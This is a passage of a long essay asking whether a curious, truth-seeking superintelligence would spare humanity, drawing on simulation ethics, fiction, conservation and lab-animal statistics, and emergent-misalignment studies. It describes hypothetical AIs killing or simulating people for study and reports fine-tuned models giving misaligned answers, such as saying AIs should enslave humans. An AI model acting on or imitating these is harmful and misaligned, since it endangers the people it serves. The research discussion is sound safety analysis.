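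Nielsen also imagines that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became a nuclear war, and that an alien arrives long afterwards to find out why Earth's radio signals stopped. An observer who had been there all along would have had to break the rule against interfering to stop the missiles and save the people it was studying.

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart offers a different explanation for the silence. He proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, until it reaches something like a black hole, which he thinks may be an ideal place to compute and learn. The civilisations eventually merge there. A message to a younger civilisation would make it more like the sender and leave it with less to contribute to the merger, so advanced civilisations might come to regard such messages as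 wrong.

Like Schmidhuber, Smart expects advanced minds to go elsewhere, but he thinks they will turn inward rather than spread through the galaxy. His reason for non-interference suits a curious AI, because he treats differences between civilisations as something to learn from. But it protects only the variety of civilisations, which the death of any one person would barely reduce. It also concerns messages between the stars, not how an AI should treat the species that built it. In Smart's account, a civilisation starts to leave when machine intelligence arrives, so an AI that believed him could think of itself as what humanity was supposed to turn into.

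Smart proposes ways to test the idea. For example, it predicts that the radio signals leaking from young civilisations should reliably stop as those civilisations advance. Astronomers have not yet found any such signals, so they cannot test this prediction.

### Scans and second runs of history

A simulation could let the AI rerun history, which it cannot do by watching living people or experimenting on them. The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that simulations which obeyed the laws of nature and let researchers vary the starting conditions would be "the holy grail for many forms of research". Researchers could use them to estimate the probability of what would have happened if things had been different, and to separate causes from correlations.

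The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 happened once and ended without a nuclear war, so nobody can tell from the outcome how likely a war was. An AI with good enough simulations could simulate the crisis a thousand times, with small differences each time, and count how many runs ended in nuclear war.

Those runs would show what a society like ours tends to do, but a simulation of the next century would soon diverge from the real one, because small errors in the starting point grow, as they do in a weather forecast. So the share of humanity's worth that a copy can capture, *s* in the earlier arithmetic, would be high for an AI interested in how such species tend to turn out, and lower for one that wanted to know what becomes of ours.

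To simulate particular people, the AI would first have to scan them. Current methods of mapping every connection in a brain begin by cutting it into thin slices. A superintelligence might invent a harmless scanner, but Alexander predicts that a maximally curious AI would still vaporise everybody after scanning them, as "unnecessary and inconvenient". It would use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, then simulate a trillion other things resembling intelligent life. Eventually it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a huge particle accelerator.

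Alexander is partly joking, and an AI that cared about what really happens next would hesitate to vaporise the living subjects. For any other question, though, they use matter, energy and time that the copies do not need.

### When the subjects are simulated people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in situations to study human psychology and society, and destroys them afterwards. He calls this mind crime, because the AI does the harm inside its own computations.

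About three billion people were alive in 1962. If 100 of the AI's 1,000 simulated missile crises ended in a war that killed a tenth of the population, 30 billion simulated people would die. The experiment would let the AI estimate the chance of war to within about two percentage points.

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) lists scientific reasons for running simulations of this kind. A superintelligence that wanted to know what aliens are like might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet. Most of the animals in those simulations would die painfully soon after birth, as wild animals do now. It might also simulate creatures that never existed, to explore the range of possible minds. Tomasik thinks that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do science and might experiment on sentient creatures, since it would need to understand the world to make more paperclips.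 Unlike an AI driven by curiosity, it would stop once further knowledge no longer helped it do that.

Sotala and Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* (2017) that an indifferent superintelligence could create vast populations that sometimes suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI might build pain into its workers if that was the most efficient way to direct them. It might leave out happiness. On one theory they discuss, positive emotions lead creatures to play, explore and build up their own resources, and an AI that wanted to stay in control might not want its workers to do these things.

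They add that much depends on what suffering requires. If it requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, few programs may be capable of it. If simple programs can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering is likely to create large numbers of them. Alexander's crude simulations may then be worse than the detailed ones. Suppose a crude simulated person takes a millionth of the computing power of a detailed one, so the AI can run a million of them instead. Even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that the crude ones can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is still a thousand times higher.

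Sotala and Gloor also report the hopeful argument that people who do cruel things are generally "not evil, just lazy" and will stop if there is an easier method. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells might one day do the same for factory farms. By the same argument, an AI would switch to painless simulations if they taught it as much. This switch is more likely to help the AI's workers than its research subjects, because an AI curious about grief has to study grief.

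### If simulations are conscious, and if they are not

Greene notes that most philosophers of mind think mental states do not depend on the material that produces them. On that view, a simulated person could be conscious and could matter as much as anyone else. The view does not specify how detailed a simulation must be to produce consciousness.

Simulation is a humane way to experiment if the simulated people feel nothing. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* points out that testing in a simulation can be more ethical than real-world testing because it can reduce danger to outsiders and suffering among participants. But if the simulated people do feel, the AI has moved the harm from a few thousand living subjects to perhaps billions of simulated ones.

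The fate of the people in Alexander's forecast also depends on whether their copies are conscious. If the copies feel nothing, everyone is dead and only an imitation of human behaviour continues. If the copies are conscious, each one remembers being the person who died, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as survival.

The AI would learn the same things from copies of people whether or not the copies were conscious, as long as they behaved like people. Alexander says it would not care whether they were conscious. It might be very curious about that, but nothing in a curiosity drive would make it stop if it learned that it was causing pain. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", so that an AI could run only programs in the first group. Nobody has such a test, and it would protect people only if somebody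 had made the AI willing to abide by it.

In February 2026 Musk told Patel that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will end it when it becomes boring, just as people end their own boring simulations. "As long as we're interesting, they'll keep paying the bills," he said. He concludes that the most interesting outcome is the most likely, because only interesting simulations survive.

The simulators in this theory are curious and powerful, and they would end a world and everyone in it if it stopped entertaining them. Musk's critics fear a curious AI would do the same.

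### Records without people

An AI could also keep records of humans without keeping humans alive. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence that values its own history might preserve human brains in amber or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. They mostly expect an AI to simply kill everyone, but they cannot rule out that it would keep records or occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. They think most of those outcomes are unhappy.

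Such records would be small. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Nobody knows how many bytes it would take to describe each one, but if ten were enough, a brain would fit into one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes). Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, records of eight billion brains would weigh about 37 tonnes, compared with some 400 million tonnes for the people themselves.

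A recording contains only what its maker thought to measure. Geneticists have extracted DNA from museum skins of birds shot in the nineteenth century by collectors who had never heard of DNA. An AI that expected to ask better questions later would have a similar reason to freeze some human bodies as well as store data, but it would not need to keep people alive for that purpose.

The ruins in Nielsen's story show what the AI would miss. His visitor can work out that the people of 1962 had nuclear weapons, large computers and probes in orbit around the Sun, but not that, had they lived, they would have sent spacecraft into interstellar space within about fifty years and put computers into almost every part of daily life.

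If aliens bought humanity's records to run digital copies of people, as in the earlier story, the AI selling the records might prefer that no humans were left alive, because living humans could offer the aliens a rival copy. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the digital humans in the alien zoo could then debate whether everyone had technically died.

### The Culture

The future Musk says he wants is very different from this. According to a transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI*, he called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels "probably the best envisioning of a future AI". In these books, superintelligences called Minds run the ships and space habitats where the Culture's people live. The people can do almost anything they like, although the Minds make most of the important decisions.

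The Minds look after people even though people add little that the Minds could not do better. They do not keep people for their novelty. Vice quotes a passage from *Excession* in which a Mind called Yawning Angel marvels at the "glacial slowness" of humans. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* in which the narrator says the Culture thought machines were more capable of being rational than people were.

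The Culture also differs from Ball's zoo because its agents meddle in other societies, believing they can make them better. An observer that wanted to keep its subjects natural would never do this. The Business Standard's *Culture* describes the series' main theme as the tension between the Culture's humane ideals and its need to intervene in less advanced civilisations.

Banks also gives the Minds the methods that make a curious AI dangerous, but has them hold back. The Culture can record a person's mind and uses the recording to revive them after a fatal accident. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, the Minds worry that a simulation accurate enough to predict a society would contain real people, and that switching it off would kill them. In *Excession*, a ship called the Grey Area reads people's minds without permission while investigating a genocide. It learns a great deal, but the other Minds despise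 it and call it by an obscene nickname.

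## What does human treatment of other animals show?

Banks's Minds are fictional, but humans are the one real case of a clever species with power over less clever ones, and both sides cite it. Musk points to chimpanzees, Scott Alexander to fruit flies, Schmidhuber to ants and Nate Soares to horses, each choosing an animal that suits his argument.

### Chimpanzees

In the February 2026 interview, Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk, who had once used chimpanzees as a warning, replied that people have made protected zones for them and have chosen not to exterminate them all, though they could. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand.

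He is right that the species survives and that the law protects it. Every country where chimpanzees live forbids people to kill, capture or trade them, according to *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), an assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of threatened species. The assessors nevertheless classed the species as Endangered and suspected that its numbers would fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050.

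Biologists recognise four subspecies of chimpanzee. Most of the figures below come from CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft report for the convention that regulates trade in wildlife. The total for the western subspecies comes from the George Wright Society's *In West Africa, chimp numbers considerably higher than previously thought*.

| Subspecies | Estimated number | Red List status | Trend |
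|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 181,000–256,000 | Endangered | Down 22–45% in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, 1994–2015 |
| Central | About 129,000 | Endangered | No statistically significant fall, 2003–2013 |
| Western | Nearly 53,000 | Critically Endangered | Down about 80%, 1990–2014 |
| Nigeria-Cameroon | 4,400–9,300 | Endangered | Expected to fall 50–80% between the mid-1980s and 2060 |

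There are roughly 370,000 to 450,000 chimpanzees, or one for every 20,000 people. These totals mostly leave out infants, because surveyors count the nests that older animals build each night. The 2003 estimate was 173,000 to 300,000, but surveyors have since found animals they had missed, including a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the increase doesn't mean that chimpanzees are recovering. CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023) reports that the status of great apes had not improved since 2018, and that eastern and western chimpanzees were projected to decline by more than 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, a population halves in under 14 years.

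Few of the people responsible for the decline of chimpanzees have anything against them. Humle and colleagues name poaching as the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, and hunters mainly want meat. Many set wire snares for other animals and catch chimpanzees by accident. Hunters also use the roads that loggers build into remote forest. West Africa had lost more than 80 per cent of its original forest by the early 2000s. In Guinea, mines for bauxite, the ore of aluminium, have contributed to a serious decline, according to Chimbo Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). *Status of apes* points out that environmental projects can also deprive apes of habitat, through dams and the nickel used in wind turbines. Musk speaks of a choice not to exterminate chimpanzees, but most of the people who decided their fate were making decisions about other things, such as how to get meat, timber or ore.

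Protected zones hold only a minority of chimpanzees. Only 17 per cent of western chimpanzees live in highly protected areas. About a third of central chimpanzees live in protected areas or logging concessions that have guards, according to A.P.E.S. wiki's *Central Chimpanzee*. In Tanzania's Greater Mahale Ecosystem, about three quarters of chimpanzees live outside the national park. Humle and colleagues thought this population was stable, but *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* later estimated, from ten years of nest counts, that it was shrinking by 2.4 per cent a year.

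The chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, have declined despite human fascination with them. Jane Goodall began studying them in 1960, and they became some of the most famous wild animals in the world. Their number fell from an estimated 150 in the early years to about 77 in 2024, according to The Citizen's *Tanapa steps up conservation efforts for Gombe chimpanzees*. Human attention also puts chimpanzees at risk, because they catch many human diseases. In several populations that have grown used to people, infectious disease is the main cause of death.

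Wild primates may fare better where scientists study them. Geneviève Campbell and colleagues found in 2011 that primates in Côte d'Ivoire's Taï National Park were more common near a long-term research site, where poachers were less active. *Primates in peril* describes an assessment of 120 areas in Africa, in which effective law enforcement did the most to maintain great apes, followed by the long-term involvement of conservation groups.

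Mountain gorillas are the best evidence for Musk's view. The population in the Virunga volcanoes had fallen to about 250 by 1981, then almost doubled between 1989 and 2010. Tourists pay large sums to see the gorillas, which helps to pay for guards, so human interest helps to keep them alive. But the guards and vets do far more than watch. Martha Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that the groups people visited daily had grown by about 4 per cent a year, while the groups they left alone had shrunk slightly. The vets had removed snares and treated sick animals, which an observer who wanted an undisturbed civilisation would not do. There are also still only about a thousand mountain gorillas.

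### Ants, horses and cows

Schmidhuber told BCG that people don't kill ants merely because they are smarter than ants. He added that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans. That is probably too high, since Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Earth's 20 quadrillion or so ants have roughly a fifth of humanity's mass. Still, there are about 2.5 million ants for each person, so ants have done well without human goodwill.

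Ants have done well because they are tiny, breed fast and can live in the cracks of a pavement. A builder who pours concrete over a nest kills thousands of ants without noticing, and the species is no worse off. Apes cannot absorb losses like that. They have one infant every four to six years, and even a little hunting can push a population into irreversible decline, according to a researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Chimpanzees and gorillas among most traded African primates, report finds* (2026). Humans are large, slow to grow up and dependent on farmland, so neglect by something powerful would probably affect them more like chimpanzees than ants. Schmidhuber's comparison also concerns species, and people's lack of interest in ants does not protect an individual ant whose nest is where they want a road.

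The horses in Soares's example lost their work when farmers bought tractors. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26 million horses and mules on American farms around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, a fall of nearly 90 per cent. Farmers bred fewer foals and sent many of their old animals to slaughter. The American Horse Council, an industry group, put the number of horses at about 6.6 million in 2023, but that figure includes horses kept off farms, so it is not strictly comparable. Most of these horses are now kept for sport or company.

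People kept 26 million horses for reasons other than curiosity, so the horses' decline isn't direct evidence of what happens when interest fades. But a curious AI would also keep people for a purpose and, like the horses' owners, might find something that served its purpose better.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that cows survive because people have not yet learned to rearrange their matter into anything they want more, and that cow numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow meat cheaply. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, thousands for every chimpanzee, but farmers slaughter most beef cattle long before old age, so a large population does not show that a species is treated well.

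### Flies, mice and monkeys

Alexander's fruit fly example is closer to Musk's argument, because scientists keep the flies to learn from them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, he also writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Curt Richter ran drowning experiments in the 1950s and got an interesting result that he could not have got by watching happy rats. Wild rats often died within minutes, but they would swim for many hours if he had briefly rescued them a few times beforehand.

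Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, the fewest in any year under a law passed in 1986, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). A procedure is anything that may cause at least as much pain or distress as a skilfully inserted needle. Nearly half of the procedures consisted of creating and breeding genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million were experiments, and 54 per cent of those were basic research, which aims to expand knowledge of living things and their environment. These roughly 710,000 procedures are the closest category in the statistics to research done out of curiosity, although many of the scientists no doubt hoped to help patients eventually. Assessors rated about 13,000 of all the experiments, or about 1 per cent, as severe.

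The count excludes fruit flies because the law covers only vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The law therefore doesn't protect some of the most closely studied animals in biology.

Animals that people feel for get more protection. Anyone who wants to experiment on a cat, dog, horse or primate must first show that no other species will do. These animals accounted for only 1 per cent of experiments, compared with 56 per cent for mice. Seven in ten mouse experiments were basic research, whereas 88 per cent of the 2,236 experiments on primates were for regulatory purposes, mainly to test the safety of medical products. Fewer than 270 primate experiments were for any other purpose, including research driven by curiosity.

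Monkeys are expensive, which explains part of the difference. But monkey brains resemble human brains much more than mouse brains do, so a neuroscientist who cared only about information would surely want more monkeys than that.

### How the United States stopped experimenting on chimpanzees

American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses and HIV for decades. By 2010, the United States and Gabon were the only countries known to still be doing invasive research on them. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, planned to move about 200 chimpanzees from New Mexico, where nobody was experimenting on them, to a laboratory in Texas. Campaigners and several senators objected, so NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health, whether chimpanzees were still necessary for research.

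An Institute of Medicine committee reported in December 2011 that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary, because scientists could use cell cultures, other animals or human volunteers. The committee could not agree on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees. NIH had asked about scientific need, but the committee added that chimpanzees are so close to humans that experimenting on them requires stronger justification. It recommended allowing biomedical experiments only if the knowledge was necessary for public health, scientists could not get it any other way, and the chimpanzees lived in suitable physical and social conditions.

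In June 2013 NIH director Francis Collins announced that the agency would retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 for future research. Two years later the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, and researchers then needed a permit for any experiment that might harm them. In November 2015 Collins decided to retire the chimpanzees kept for research too. Since 2013 NIH had received one application to use chimpanzees, and the applicants had withdrawn it.

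A single application suggests that demand had collapsed, although the new rules must have discouraged people from applying. Scientists remained interested in chimpanzees. They still study their behaviour and genes, and some wanted to continue invasive work. Peter Walsh led one of the last trials on captive chimpanzees, which tested an oral Ebola vaccine meant for wild apes, and he argued that ending such trials would harm conservation.

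Reduced need for chimpanzees made the decision easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because American researchers don't have to show that an experiment on mice is necessary for public health, as they did for chimpanzees. The country's main animal welfare law does not cover mice bred for research. Ethical concerns led to a higher standard for chimpanzees, and few projects could meet it because alternatives were available. Britain had stopped licensing experiments on great apes in 1997, explicitly on moral grounds.

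The treatment of the animals after the research supports this reading. In 2000, Congress created a sanctuary system for retired research chimpanzees, where keepers may feed and nurse an animal for decades after its last experiment. Laboratories usually kill mice once they have the data. Curiosity alone would explain how people treat the mice, but not why they keep sanctuaries for the chimpanzees.

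### Collectors

Curiosity has also helped drive a species to extinction. By the early nineteenth century, hunters had killed most of the world's great auks, large flightless seabirds, for meat and feathers. As the birds grew rare, collectors paid more for skins and eggs. In June 1844, fishermen on the island of Eldey, off Iceland, strangled the last known breeding pair for a specimen dealer.

People have done similar things to one another. A 2023 letter to the Guardian cited the way institutions of curiosity treated the people they studied under colonialism. In 1897, for example, the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inughuit from Greenland to the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where four of them soon died of disease. Museum staff kept the skeleton of one of the dead, Qisuk, and staged a burial so that his young son Minik would believe his father was in the ground. The museum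 returned all four people's remains to Greenland in 1993.

These curators belonged to the same species as Minik, could talk to him and were interested in him. Their interest did him little good because they thought of his family as specimens. Museums changed their practice after descendants and campaigners made them see the remains as somebody's relatives. This was a change in morals and owed little to any loss of interest in anatomy.

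### Where the comparison fails

Animals have fared best where people were curious about them and cared what happened to them. Even then, much depended on whether anyone else wanted their land. An AI might differ from people on both counts.

Humans are apes and mammals, and they find it easiest to sympathise with animals that have faces and raise their young. A superintelligence would have no such kinship with people. Affection can also be bad for the animal. CITES describes a study in which people watched videos of humans handling rescued orangutans and afterwards wanted one as a pet. An AI that was fond of humans in that way might keep them alive but not let them live as they pleased.

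Some of the reasons humans fail to protect animals would matter less for a superintelligence. Many African parks have too few guards and too little money, and some of the poachers around them are poor people looking for food. If a superintelligence cared about humans even slightly, it would have no such shortages.

But the limits of human ability have also protected animals. *Primates in peril* notes that the world's protected areas tend to be on land that has little value and that few people want to convert. Chimpanzees still have some of their forest partly because nobody has yet found it worth clearing, and an AI with better technology might find a use for nearly all of it. People also can't build a substitute for a chimpanzee, while a superintelligence might be able to simulate humans or design something it found more informative.

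Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees, other people cut down their forests, and governments could in principle restrain the loggers for the researchers' sake. A single AI in control of the solar system would do both the research and the mining. If it wanted only to learn, it would have no separate reason to protect humans when it expected to learn more from mining.

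## Would an AI that seeks the truth come to care about people?

The United States stopped experimenting on chimpanzees partly because many Americans came to think it was wrong. If they had discovered a moral truth, a superintelligence might discover it too and apply it to how it treats us. Musk seems to count on something like this when he says that a maximally truth-seeking and curious AI will foster humanity. He also claims that an AI forced to say false things will become dangerous. He could be right about that even if seeking the truth would not lead an AI to care about people.

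### Knowing and wanting

The main objection to the first claim is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The standard formula for a rational choice shows why:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

P is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, which evidence can correct, and V is how much it wants that outcome. Suppose two AIs agree that levelling a town to build a telescope would kill the residents and reveal a thousand new galaxies. One cares about the residents and the other only about galaxies, so they make opposite choices. Learning more facts won't resolve their disagreement, because it isn't about facts.

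True beliefs help an agent that already cares about people treat them better. Doctors bled patients for centuries because they thought it helped, and stopped once they learned that it did harm. A doctor who didn't care whether patients lived could have learned the same thing and kept bleeding them.

The argument that a truth-seeking AI would come to care about people starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A superintelligence should be able to discover these truths, but it might learn that cruelty is wrong and not care. The argument therefore also needs moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses this argument and a second one, that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other, so no mind could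 be brilliant at everything except ethics.

Pain is the best example for moral realists. Someone who has had a kidney stone seems to know that agony is bad, not just that certain nerves were firing, and a mind that understood people completely would presumably know it too. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

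Internalism also implies only that moral beliefs provide some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. Many people believe that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. Weak motivation might be enough if an AI would give up as little by sparing people as Christiano estimates. But nobody knows whether the moral truth requires sparing people. If it required maximising happiness, an AI that acted on it might replace people with happier beings.

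The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that moral knowledge grows the way scientific knowledge does, through people guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that progress in each helps the other. Scientists make progress only if they value truth and welcome criticism, and if their society tolerates dissent. Deutsch thinks that a machine able to create new explanations would be a person, capable of criticising its own aims as well as its theories of physics. On this view, an AI that could question everything except its final goal would be a poor thinker.

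I find this argument more persuasive about civilisations than about single minds. In 1720 Isaac Newton, who had explained the orbits of the planets, held shares in the South Sea Company, which supplied enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Moral knowledge did grow in that time, but it grew because enslaved people resisted and campaigners could appeal to sympathy other Britons already felt. A superintelligence in full control might have no critics it needed to listen to. It could also accept that its goal was arbitrary and still keep it, because changing the goal would get it less of what it wanted. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if they were sure it would make them happier.

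Alexander hopes for a version of Deutsch's process. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, he describes how people who accepted slavery noticed that it contradicted their belief in kindness and freedom, and gave it up. He would like an AI to reason the same way, starting from the idea of morality in human literature. But in his account, this reasoning has to start from good principles. Musk told Patel that Grok's axioms should be as close to true as possible and should not contradict one another, but an AI that cared only about galaxies could meet both conditions.

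### Physicists who served bad governments

Patel made a similar objection. Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new science, he argued, so they must have been good at seeking the truth in their field, but nobody would have wanted them to grow more and more powerful. He asked why a Grok that was excellent at physics would care about human consciousness.

Musk answered that physicists in those countries had to be very truth-seeking to make anything work, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was put on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. Patel replied that von Braun then helped the Nazis, and that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was an enthusiastic Nazi.

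Both men got some of the history wrong. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, partly over remarks about spaceflight, but released him within weeks, and no court had sentenced him. He belonged to the Nazi Party and the SS, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died at the factory that built his V-2 rockets. Heisenberg worked on Germany's uranium project but never joined the party. A better example for Patel would have been Pascual Jordan, a founder of quantum mechanics who joined the party and its stormtroopers in 1933.

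Musk could have supported his view by citing Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later risked his freedom to campaign for human rights, or Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates whose Nazi politics led them to reject Einstein's relativity as "Jewish physics". But Jordan defended relativity and was still a Nazi. Skill at physics seems to have been compatible with almost any politics, even among people, who have far more in common with one another than an AI need have with them.

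Musk's defence also gives people little reason to trust an AI. Mowshowitz remarks that these governments were content for their physicists to care whether the rockets went up and not where they came down. An AI that served its owners in the same way would be as safe as its owners. A superintelligence that had escaped human control would no longer be stuck in anyone's system, so its actions would depend on its own values, which people could not have learned from its work in physics.

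Truth-seeking is also different from honesty, because someone can know the facts and still lie about them, as the best swindlers do. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket will blow up no matter what its designer says. Patel agreed that nobody can fool physics but said that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk replied, correctly, that humans fool one another all the time.

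### Musk's case against programmed morality

Musk's first reason for avoiding programmed morality is that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathises, because he finds it creepy to build one culture's values into an AI and fears that doing so could end moral progress. But he points out that Musk is still choosing the AI's goal, only indirectly and with no way to reverse the choice. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. Training for truth also raises a problem similar to Musk's, since somebody has to decide which answers to contested questions count as true.

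Musk's second reason is the Waluigi effect, named after the sinister counterpart of Luigi, a hero of the Super Mario games. "If you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi," he said in 2023. On this view, an AI has to represent good behaviour in order to aim at it, and a small change could then reverse the aim. In mathematical terms, if a list of numbers v points towards kindness, then −v points towards cruelty.

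Alexander doubts that training an AI to hold a value often produces the opposite. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he has never seen that training turn it into a Nazi. In his experience, it refuses to say good things about Hitler even after being asked the same about a series of other historical figures. Some human cases look similar, such as children of very strict religious families who become punk rockers, but he thinks they are simply angry at having been oppressed. He adds that if the problem were real, training an AI to be curious wouldn't solve it. The opposite of a maximally curious AI would be one that loves boredom, and it might sterilise the Earth and replace cities with moon dust because it found cities too interesting.

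The third reason comes from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. As Musk tells it, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, so it concluded that it had to take them there dead. He thinks Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the story, meant that nobody should make an AI lie. Musk told Patel that making an AI say things it doesn't believe "can make it go insane and do terrible things".

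Clarke's novel gives Musk some support, because its HAL breaks down under the strain of keeping the secret. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from Musk's version of the plot, which is that HAL did what its makers asked for, not what they wanted. Killing the astronauts satisfied both of its orders. HAL would have had no reason to kill anyone without the secret, but if it had cared about the crew, it would have found another way to keep the secret, or told them. The story therefore supports giving an AI morals as much as it supports letting it tell the truth.

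### Training a model to give wrong answers

Since 2025, researchers have tested something close to Musk's third reason. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, sometimes answering that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model gave none. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to many others emergent misalignment.

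In another version, the users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not become misaligned. So the change depended both on the faulty code and on the model passing it off as sound to users who hadn't asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on wrong answers became misaligned in every field, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. One model trained only on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.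 Models trained on the correct answers showed no misalignment.

The team also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of activity that was strongest when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that the human writing a model learns from contains many such characters, and that training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate them. Some reasoning models trained with rewards for wrong answers described themselves in their working notes as having a "bad boy" persona.

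Musk fears that teaching an AI to be good makes it easy to turn bad, a version of the idea known as the Waluigi effect, but experiments by Wang and colleagues count against this. They repeated their tests on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. When they trained models with rewards instead of written examples, the ones without safety training became more misaligned than the ones with it. The misaligned behavior seems to come from the human writing that models learn from, not from the safety training that follows.

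### Falsehood without harm

Bad medical advice is both harmful and false, so these experiments can't show whether the harmfulness or the falsehood causes the damage. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Knowingly Wrong* by using harmless falsehoods about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted wrong answers into five levels and trained a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each. A trivia answer at the lowest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

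Among models trained on wrong answers in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the worst. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the normal rate. The misaligned models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still rated the true answers as more likely in multiple-choice tests. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

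They tested the idea with 12 facts about recent events that the model knew well. To generate false answers about each fact, they either told the model to assert a falsehood and never admit that it was false, or described a world in which the falsehood was true and what had followed from it. They then trained the model on the answers, without those instructions. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on answers from the described world caused less misalignment than training on the ordered lies. Among models trained on the ordered lies, those that still believed the truth more firmly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

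This is the best evidence for Musk's third reason, and it is surprisingly close to what he said. An AI trained to say things it doesn't believe can become much worse in ways unrelated to the lie. Developers might not anticipate this, because a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the false material.

But the danger came mostly from insincerity, and a model that believes a falsehood is not being insincere when it repeats it. A government that wanted an AI to spread propaganda could therefore reduce the risk by deceiving the AI more thoroughly. The study did not cover training a model to dodge questions or withhold answers, which is much of what people mean when they call a chatbot politically correct. Encouraging political incorrectness does not solve the problem either, since Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

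"Insane" is also too strong a word for most of these models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier, but larger models were more susceptible.

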